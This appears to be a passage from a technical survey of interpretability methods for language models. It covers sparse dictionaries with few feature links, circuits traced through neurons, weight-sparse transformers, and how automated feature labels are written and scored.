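Most feature dictionaries limit how many features are active, but not how many links connect them. With 32 active features before an MLP and 32 after it, a single token can have up to 1,024 links. Some researchers have therefore trained dictionaries in which each feature depends on only a few other features. Others have dropped the dictionary and traced circuits through the model's own neurons.

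### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. They added a penalty on the Jacobian between the two sets of features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert .$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $k$ is the number of active features in each SAE, and $J_{ij}$ is the change in output feature $i$ per unit change in input feature $j$. The penalty favours a few strong links over many weak ones. For a given output feature, four input features with slopes of 0.5 add 2 to the sum, while a single input feature with a slope of 1 adds only 1, even though the squared slopes total 1 in both cases.

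Two dictionaries of 32,000 features each have about a billion possible links between them. Only links between active features matter for a given token, and with $k = 32$ active features in each dictionary, there are at most 1,024 of these. Training a pair with the penalty on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two ordinary SAEs.

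On Pythia-410M, a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 made the links much sparser while reconstruction and the model's text predictions got only slightly worse. Larger penalties did more damage, almost all of it in the output SAE. Automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. The links were also much sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights. This comparison is a useful control because earlier work that Farnik and colleagues cite found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on random and trained transformers.

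A slope describes only small changes, so a link with a slope of zero might still matter if the input feature changed a lot. To check, the researchers lowered input features, whose median activation was 2.5, by 1. For 97.7% of pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. Many of the exceptions involved output features close to the cutoff below which they switch off.

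This test held everything else on the prompt fixed. On another prompt, different neurons may be active and the slope may change, as in the earlier example of two ReLU neurons. Jacobian SAEs therefore reduce the number of links on each prompt, but unlike transcoders, they don't give those links fixed strengths. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues tested it only on models with at most 410 million parameters and an older MLP design.

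### Scoring the links

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, proposed a score for how many links a pair of SAEs needs. They rank the links by estimated importance, keep only the top $n$, and measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against $n$, and lower is better. Poor reconstruction also raises the score, because it changes the predictions.

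The main test used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Summed over layers, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. They were also worse in the first layer, where their score was about seven times as high, probably because $\lambda$ was badly chosen. Both scores in that layer were too small to affect the total much.

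Fillingham and colleagues also introduced *Staircase SAEs*, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features from earlier layers plus some new ones, so a concept that persists across layers can keep the same feature. Larger dictionaries have more possible links, so the researchers also report a relative score, which is the area divided by the number of possible links. Across whole transformer blocks, Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 63%, but their absolute score was 29% worse.

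The division accounts for the difference. At the last block, the two Staircase dictionaries are four and five times as wide as the ordinary ones, so they have 20 times as many possible links. Their absolute score is 2.26 times as high. Dividing 2.26 by 20 gives 0.11, which counts as an 89% improvement in the relative score. The absolute score seems more relevant to someone reading the circuit, because unused links don't make the others easier to understand. The result for the MLP part of each block is more convincing, because Staircase SAEs also improved the absolute score there, by 19%. On GPT-2 small, the researchers report a 39% improvement in the relative score.

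### Fixed links between few features

A more direct approach is to limit the virtual weights themselves. In a preliminary experiment on the six-layer Pythia-70M, one researcher trained CLTs and attention SAEs with a mask over their virtual weights. The mask makes any two features either always connected or never connected, and training penalises the number of connections. In principle this removes interference weights, and unlike TWERA, it can keep a strong inhibitory link between features that are never active together.

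The dictionaries process each training text twice. In one pass, features take the original model's activations as input, as usual. In the other, each feature receives input only from the earlier features connected to it, and the original model supplies just the attention patterns and normalisation scales. Training rewards good reconstruction in both passes and agreement between them.

Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, but the error stayed high even without a mask because mistakes built up from layer to layer. Many features were never active, which also happened in ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison. In a version with about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, but 100 connections are still a lot to read. Narrow features increase the number, since a later feature for animals may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard"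 and "cat". The mask also needs an entry for every pair of features, which would take too much memory in a large model.

Penalising links might discourage CLTs from skipping steps. In the Boolean model from the previous section, the correct circuit has 12 links (two into each of e, f, g and h, and four into i). The lookup table has 24 if four of its features read all four inputs and the other four read two each. A penalty on links would therefore favour the correct circuit, whereas the usual sparsity penalty favours the lookup table. But the Pythia experiment did not penalise links from the token embeddings. If links from the inputs are likewise unpenalised in the Boolean model, the lookup table has no penalised links and the correct circuit has four, so the CLT again has an incentive to skip steps.

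### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron's input weights work like the encoder of a transcoder feature, and its output weights work like the decoder. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model's own computation. But neuron circuits had seemed far too large, as in Marks and colleagues' study of subject-verb agreement.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its second matrix. Nothing in the MLP singles out these coordinates, and any direction in the output space can represent a concept. The MLP does single out the activations between its two matrices, because it applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

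Arora and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four types of sentence, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Besides faithfulness, they measured *completeness*, which here means how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is ablated, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and only somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

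A better way of estimating importance, called *RelP*, closed the remaining gap. Earlier work averaged slopes over ten points, which takes ten backward passes and can be inaccurate. RelP takes one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, much as the local replacement model does with normalisation. For example, the function SiLU turns an input of 2 into about 1.76, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88 on that prompt. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP gives each half the credit.

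With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as many as were needed with SAE features. The comparison may understate the neurons' performance, because the SAE circuits could again include error nodes.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many links. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

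They also asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match those that Anthropic found with CLTs in a different model. Steering any group except "state" changed the top answer in the expected way. For instance, when the researchers suppressed "Texas", the model named the capitals of other states.

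Choosing 23 neurons by hand makes it easier to find the expected pattern. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron gave a stronger result, switching the answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 such questions.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons make good units, some transcoder features may be copies of neurons. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski looked for such copies in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

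The neurons in these models are *gated*, which means that their activation is a product,

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x .$$

When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and the direction that changes $a$ fastest is approximately $u\,w_{\mathrm{gate}} + g\,w_{\mathrm{up}}$. This direction is $2(w_{\mathrm{up}} + w_{\mathrm{gate}})$ when $g$ and $u$ are both 2, and $2(w_{\mathrm{up}} - w_{\mathrm{gate}})$ when $g$ is 2 and $u$ is −2. A strongly active neuron therefore responds to one direction when its activation is positive and another when negative, so the researchers count it as two units.

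They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder has a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with one of these directions and its decoder passes the same threshold with that neuron's output weights. With the lower threshold, neuron features made up 38 to 83% of all feature activations two thirds of the way through the models. They made up a much smaller share of the dictionaries, but each was active far more often than other features.

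Shabalin and Piotrowski summarise this as over half of activations in late layers, but this doesn't hold for every transcoder. With the higher threshold, the share averaged over the second half of each model ranged from 14 to 59% and exceeded half in only seven of the 13 transcoders. In the early layers of attribution graphs, at most a third of the feature nodes were neuron features.

Some of these copies are very important to the model's performance. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for those neurons in three transcoders, and ablating the features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

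Neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's similarity to the MLP was about 0.3. Neuron features alone did just as well, while all other features together reached only about 0.05. This is partly true by definition, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron also copies its term. But the other features could have matched the Jacobian by combining several neurons, and they mostly didn't.

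#### Which features come back

The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initialization and counted the features that appeared in both. The table shows the results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Transcoder | Features found in both runs | Neuron features | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
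| TopK, 256,000 features | 20,400 | 14,200 | 62% |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 | 48% |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 19% |

Most recurring features in the smaller TopK transcoders are neuron features, and making the dictionary larger adds few stable features of other kinds. But in the JumpReLU transcoder, at least 54,000 recurring features don't match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features. This matters because the public Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 transcoders in their study also use JumpReLU.

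TopK training may leave many features partly random. The encoders of features that didn't match neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values, while the encoders of features that did match neurons had moved well away from theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features of both kinds had moved. When the researchers started TopK encoders near neuron directions, 92% of features ended up with an encoder similarity above 0.5, compared with 11% before, and training reached the same loss sooner.

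They also looked briefly at two public CLTs and found that the more strongly a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that cross-layer links may therefore be unfaithful to the model. But a feature that correctly represented a concept spread over neurons in several layers wouldn't resemble any single neuron either.

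### Why neurons came last

In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron whose activation fell below a threshold to zero and measured how well the rest could replace the MLPs. The neurons came last, behind both CLTs and PLTs, in reconstruction and in matching the model's predictions.

The zeroed neurons can have a large combined effect. Suppose one strong neuron writes 3 units in some direction and 100 weak ones each write 0.05 units in the same direction. Removing the weak ones loses 5 of the 8 units. A single threshold for all layers would also be a problem in some models. In Qwen 3, for example, neuron activations grow about tenfold from early to late layers, so a threshold that suits one layer may remove far too much in another.

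Shabalin and Piotrowski instead kept a fixed number of the most active neurons in each layer. On Gemma 3 4B, these neurons alone gave a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the MLP's output. The researchers then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output. With this correction, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error remained higher. The pattern also held in other models. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

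The comparison may favour neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions. Similar training had brought GPT-2 transcoders closer to the original model's predictions. Still, a simple correction improved the neurons so much that their last place was due more to how Anthropic pruned them than to neurons in general.

Replacing an MLP with a few of its neurons is also a different task from tracing a circuit through all of them. Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't report testing its tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features. Ameisen and colleagues themselves write that attribution graphs can use neurons as nodes and still give useful insights.

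### What neurons miss

Transcoders are much better than neurons at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the single unit in the first six layers that best detected the phrase. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases when the units were transcoder features and for none when they were neurons.

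The size of this advantage depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% for transcoder features and 0.6% for neurons, but only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder. A model with many more neurons may also have more specific ones. In Gemma 4 26B, which divides its MLPs into many small experts, neurons succeeded for 20.1% of the phrases.

Neurons did better on broader concepts. On 113 classification tasks covering topics such as sentiment, code and toxicity, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

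Neurons are less consistent when they are only moderately active. Claude Haiku had to decide which of two units a text excerpt belonged to. It did about equally well for neurons and transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when the excerpts came from the full range. A circuit may depend on the weaker activations, so a neuron's strongest examples can mislead us about its role.

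For one prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons in layer 22 that also responded to other things. The transcoder had features specifically for "red", each combining two to four neurons. Such features are easier to read, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents their concepts.

Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from the public Gemma 3 transcoders at 10 to 100 active units per token. They did not score lower than graphs from TopK transcoders.

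### Training the model to have fewer links

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the language model itself. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

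The circuit that chooses the right quotation mark to close a string has just 12 nodes and nine links. One neuron detects the opening quote, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head moves this information to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal, and the model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

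The three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied closely were ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be understood one at a time, which is not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

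To apply the method to an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the existing model's activations, the existing model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that the translated signals influence the existing model, but it could still compute its answers by different steps from the sparse model's.

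## Explaining a feature by what activates it

Few features become part of a traced circuit. Even in a small weight-sparse model, tracing one circuit took researchers about a day, and the largest dictionaries have tens of millions of features. Researchers therefore usually describe a feature from the texts on which it is active, and these descriptions are called *labels*. If labels also showed what each feature does, circuit tracing might rarely be necessary.

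### Writing and scoring a label

The usual procedure, which researchers at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023, has three steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and collect passages on which the feature is active.
2. Show some of them to a person or a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a language model and measure how well it predicts the feature's activity on new passages.

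*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a typical example. The researchers grouped documents by how strongly they activated a feature, with a separate group for those that didn't activate it. They took ten documents from across the groups, cut each to a snippet around its most active token, and asked a small Gemini model for a description of the feature in at most 20 words. The same model then used the description to guess which group each of 50 documents belonged to. The score was the rank correlation between the guesses and the true groups.

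OpenAI's original test, *simulation*, is more detailed. A language model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Suppose a feature's activation is 8 on "melon" in "She ate a ripe melon" and 0 on the other four words. If the model predicts 4 for "ripe", 8 for "melon" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.875.

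Predicting every token takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use simpler tests.

| Test | What the judging model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Detection | whether a passage activates the feature, given the label |
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones the label describes |
| Sort test | which of two features a passage belongs to, given examples of each |

A sort test doesn't need a label, so it measures how easy features are to tell apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski used this kind of test to compare neurons with transcoder features.

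Puri and colleagues' FADE framework, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues use in *Circuit Insights*, scores a label on four measures:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Can a language model use the label to write texts that activate the feature? |
| Responsiveness | Is the feature more active on texts that fit the label than on random text? |
| Purity | Is the feature active mainly on texts that fit the label? |
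| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's activation move the output in the direction the label implies? |

The measures catch different errors. If a feature is active only on watermelons, the label "fruit" is too broad, and many texts written to match the label will fail to activate the feature. A label can also be too narrow. If a feature that is active on all fruit is labeled "watermelon", texts about apples will activate it as well as texts about watermelons, so purity is low. Faithfulness is the only one of the four measures that concerns the feature's effects, and none of them concerns its causes.

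### The case for doing without circuits

The argument that labels can replace circuits has three premises:

- A good label predicts when a feature is active.
- When a feature is active shows what it means.
- What a feature means shows what it does.

Suppose a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the features labelled "Texas" and "say a capital" are active. If the premises hold, we can guess, without measuring any links, how the model found the answer.

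In the Gemini example, 60 documents were enough to write and check each label, and the same program can process millions of features. The method also works for any dictionary, including those with features that are hard to trace, such as the MLP-encoder features that did best in O'Neill and colleagues' test. Labels for SAE features also avoid the risk that a replacement model will skip steps.

### How well labels predict activity

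A feature's label can score almost perfectly on a detection test and still be wrong about most of the passages it describes. Suppose 1,000 passages in a collection of a million mention watermelons, and a feature is active on 200 of them and on no others. The test uses 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. All of the first group mention watermelons, and almost certainly none of the second group do. The label "watermelons" then gets a perfect score, even though the feature is inactive on 80% of the passages that mention watermelons.

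In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such features in a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new passages that activated it. They left labels out of the prompt because, in early experiments, adding an automated label had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently since many labels were too general.

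Most features scored well on sensitivity, but some with good labels did not. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these had 0.2 or less. Poorly written passages don't seem to explain the low scores. Human raters, who did not know where each passage came from, judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

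On these numbers, about 6% of well-labelled features are unreliable. The study kept 2,061 of its initial 10,000 features, excluding those that were too rarely active and those that often became inactive when the researchers cut their examples to ten tokens on either side. The latter probably depend on longer context, which makes them harder to label, so 6% may be too low for the dictionary as a whole. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, which is a problem for a method whose main attraction is scale.

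#### What the scores measure

The tests also have flaws. The website Neuronpedia stores labels and scores for many public dictionaries. In its fuzzing tests on GPT-2 small, passages that activated a feature had an average of 1.9 marked tokens, while those that didn't had 3.6. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) used this difference to build a rule that ignores the label and the text. For each feature, the rule is given the number of marked tokens in the inactive passages and classifies any passage with a different number as active. Its accuracy, averaged over active and inactive passages, was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels. A version that wasn't given the number reached 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

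Simulation tests on Neuronpedia's examples have a similar flaw. The website cuts each passage around its most active token, so the peak is on the middle token 91.3% of the time. Always predicting activity on the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.73.

The labels do contain information that a language model can use. Chen found no sign that the two stored scorers were counting marks, and removing the cue didn't change the average score of the one retested. With passages cut at random positions, another scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. But a score of 0.8 or 0.9 on the usual tests is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule like Chen's would get. Chen did not find that published rankings of dictionaries were wrong.

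For individual features, the scores are also noisy. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

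If the variance between features is 1 and the variance between repeated scores of the same feature is 4, the ICC is 0.2. Anything below 0.5 is considered poor.

Drawing only a new random sample of activating passages gave an ICC between −0.08 and 0.35 for all four scores tested. In most cases, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another no more than chance would predict. Rewording the labels affected simulation and detection scores much less. Their ICC stayed above 0.8, so these scores do respond to what a label means. Averages over many features were also fairly stable, but an average doesn't help someone who needs to rely on the labels of 20 particular features in a circuit.

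#### Good labels for an untrained model

Even a label that predicts activity well may describe nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the trained versions scored higher in smaller models.

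One possible reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. The word "watermelon" always enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for it even after several random layers. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

In the random models, features at every depth were usually active on one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This suggests that the trained model had more abstract features, although the average label score didn't reflect this difference.

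Looking for abstract features isn't a complete solution, however, because Korznikov and colleagues also found them in their partly random SAEs. Those SAEs decomposed the activations of a trained language model, so the abstract concepts could have come from the activations even though much of the dictionary was random.

### When two labels fit the same texts

The second premise, that a feature's activity shows its meaning, fails when the available texts fit more than one meaning. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku as "sum ends in 5" after looking at ordinary texts that activated it and what came next in them. The feature is actually active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

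Every text that activates this feature contains a sum ending in 5, so the label "sums ending in 5" fits them all, as does the narrower label "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The broader label is wrong, because sums such as 17 + 28 also end in 5 but don't activate the feature. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 end in 5, but at most 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A normal detection test would probably miss the error, because its inactive passages are random texts and few of them contain any sum.

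The wrong label also distorts the explanation of the circuit. In the correct explanation, features for the final digits activate the "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. With the wrong label, the last two features seem to represent the same thing, so the explanation leaves out the addition step.

Knowing how a feature gets its input could have raised doubts about the wrong label. If a CLT feature receives separate contributions from two numbers, its pre-activations satisfy

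$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4),$$

because each side contains the same four contributions. Suppose the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so (taking the threshold as zero) the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither equals 5. A feature that reads only the two numbers therefore can't recognise every sum of 5 and nothing else. It needs an intermediate step, and features like "6 + 9" provide one.

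Ameisen and colleagues found the right label by plotting the feature's activation for all 10,000 sums. The plot is also activation data, so the earlier mistake came from the choice of texts. When a task is small enough to list every input, activations show exactly which ones a feature responds to. Nobody can list all the inputs to a feature for, say, refusing a request, and the researchers expect mistakes to be much more common for such features. They had written the wrong labels themselves, and they generally found their own labels more reliable than automated ones.

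### What a feature does

A label can also describe a feature's inputs correctly and miss its effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe feature 91 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, which is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs. It mainly makes the model write "the basis of" or "based on". For example, the model continues "shall be conducted on" with "the basis of". After a sentence ending in "is proposed", it writes "based on" several words into the next sentence. A reader who saw only the active tokens would probably call this a feature for prepositions and verbs.

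The researchers calculated these effects with attention and other nonlinear steps frozen, so the results are estimates of the feature's influence. They also traced only the feature's effect on the output, which doesn't require a full circuit.

A simpler way to describe a feature's effects is to list the tokens that its decoder direction promotes most directly. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed adding this kind of *output-based description* to labels drawn from activating texts. Making the list requires no text, but the list shows only single tokens and leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

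#### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the weights more widely. They compare each feature's encoder with the input vectors of all tokens to see what the feature recognises, and its decoder with their output vectors to see what it promotes. They call a feature *semantic* if the ten tokens ranked highest in such a comparison are similar in spelling and meaning, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

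By this standard, about a quarter of SAE features in Gemma 2 promote a clear set of output tokens. That share depends on the cutoffs. The researchers set each one at the median of a chosen layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The trend across layers is less sensitive to the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features promote a clear set of tokens, but more than half of the features in the last layer do. Many early features instead recognise particular input tokens, so describing an early Llama feature by its outputs is of little use.

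Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablation. They removed each semantic feature and, separately, a non-semantic feature of similar size at the same position, then compared the effects on the semantic feature's top token. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is partly by construction, since they chose the token that the semantic feature's decoder pointed towards.

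The more important result for the third premise concerns attention. Some features mainly change where the next layer attends from a position, or how much attention that position receives. For example, a feature active on closing brackets might make the model attend to the matching opening bracket. The label "closing brackets" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal that role. Liu and Deng found features with specialised attention roles at every depth. Removing a feature that directs a position's attention typically changed the predicted attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. For features that attract attention, the factor was at least 9.

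The weights therefore reveal effects that labels don't describe. But Liu and Deng's analysis covers only the next attention layer and direct effects on tokens, and it doesn't show which earlier features activate a feature. Even a complete list of a feature's possible effects wouldn't show which ones mattered on a given prompt. For example, the "Texas" feature could be active while the model gets "Austin" from a memorised link to Dallas.

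### Labels from weights and circuits

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tried to improve labels with information about causes. They developed two methods for transcoders. *WeightLens* uses only the weights and a quick check:

1. Find the tokens whose input vectors match the feature's encoder unusually well.
2. Find earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
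3. Run each candidate token through the model and keep only those that activate the feature.

The last step matters because a large virtual weight may be interference. It also limits WeightLens to describing features that respond to a token regardless of context. WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Valid descriptions were rarest in the middle layers of the two newer models, where many features depend heavily on context.

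For the features it could describe in Gemma-2-2B, WeightLens matched or beat activation-based labels on clarity and responsiveness, without needing a text collection or a second language model. Activation-based labels had higher purity, probably because WeightLens's list of tokens leaves out contexts that also activate the feature. The features that WeightLens couldn't describe also had poor activation-based labels.

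*CircuitLens* is for features that depend on context. It collects 100 passages that activate a feature, from weakly to strongly, and uses attribution through attention heads to find the earlier words that contributed most. It hides the rest of each passage from the language model that writes the label. It can also mark which of the next 15 words generated by the model being studied were influenced by the feature. *CircuitLens* found the "based on" feature this way.

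CircuitLens then groups the passages by which earlier features and attention heads contributed, and labels each group separately. Features averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B and 4.5 in layer 7. Some of these groups may be parts of the same circuit, since the researchers say the grouping still needs tuning. Even so, a single label based on the most active passages could easily miss several ways of activating a feature.

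Judging by the scores, knowing the circuit modestly improves labels. With 24 million tokens of text, CircuitLens was competitive with a standard method that used 2.3 billion, and it produced far fewer labels with extremely low clarity. However, it did best with the larger collection, and it still needs activating texts and a language model to write the labels.

Faithfulness was low for every method, including the standard ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that changing a single transcoder feature rarely has much effect because other features have similar effects. That makes faithfulness a poor way to choose between the methods. The other three measures test only when a feature is active, so a label would not score higher on them for also identifying the right causes.

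### Explainers that test their own labels

An explainer can look for texts that would prove its label wrong. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with four possible labels for a feature. For each label, GPT-5 writes a test text, measures the feature's activation on it, and then accepts, revises or rejects the label. The system repeats this until it has decided on every label or reached a limit. It can accept more than one label, so it can describe a feature with several meanings.

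The ordinary label for one feature in Qwen3-4B was "English negative contractions", but "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature. SAGE narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". The same kind of test could have corrected Ameisen and colleagues' addition label, since a text containing 17 + 28 should activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with labels from Neuronpedia's method, which also used GPT-5. *Generative accuracy* measures how often texts written from the label activate the feature, and *predictive accuracy* measures how well the label predicts activations on held-out text. The table gives results for the earliest and latest layers they tested.

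| Model and layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

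The ordinary labels look much worse on the generative test. In layer 23, most texts written to fit them did not activate the feature, which is further evidence against the first premise. SAGE's labels do considerably better, but SAGE revises them by writing texts and checking activations, so we would expect it to do well on this test. Its gains in predictive accuracy are smaller. The study used only ten features per layer, so individual numbers in the table could easily change with a different sample.

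*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that keeps separate hypotheses about what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. To test the first, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't, so an overly broad label is less likely to pass. Because the hypotheses are separate, the agent has to check whether a feature's meaning on the input side fits its effect, rather than assume the third premise.

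Another approach is to train the explainer on the results of such tests. In He, Zhao and colleagues' *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model receives a feature's direction as a vector inserted into its residual stream and writes several possible labels. A second model writes texts that fit each label. Training favours labels whose texts activate the feature strongly over plausible labels whose texts don't. A label's score is the highest activation among its texts, so it can score well even if most of them don't activate the feature strongly.

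In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this raised generative accuracy to 46%, compared with 40% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The output score, which measures how well a label matches the feature's effect on the output, also rose from 63% to 71%, although training had rewarded only activation. This gives some support to the third premise, since labels that were better at activating features also described their effects better. But the link didn't hold in one layer of Gemma 2 27B, where generative accuracy rose from 19% to 27% while the output score fell slightly below that of the Claude labels.

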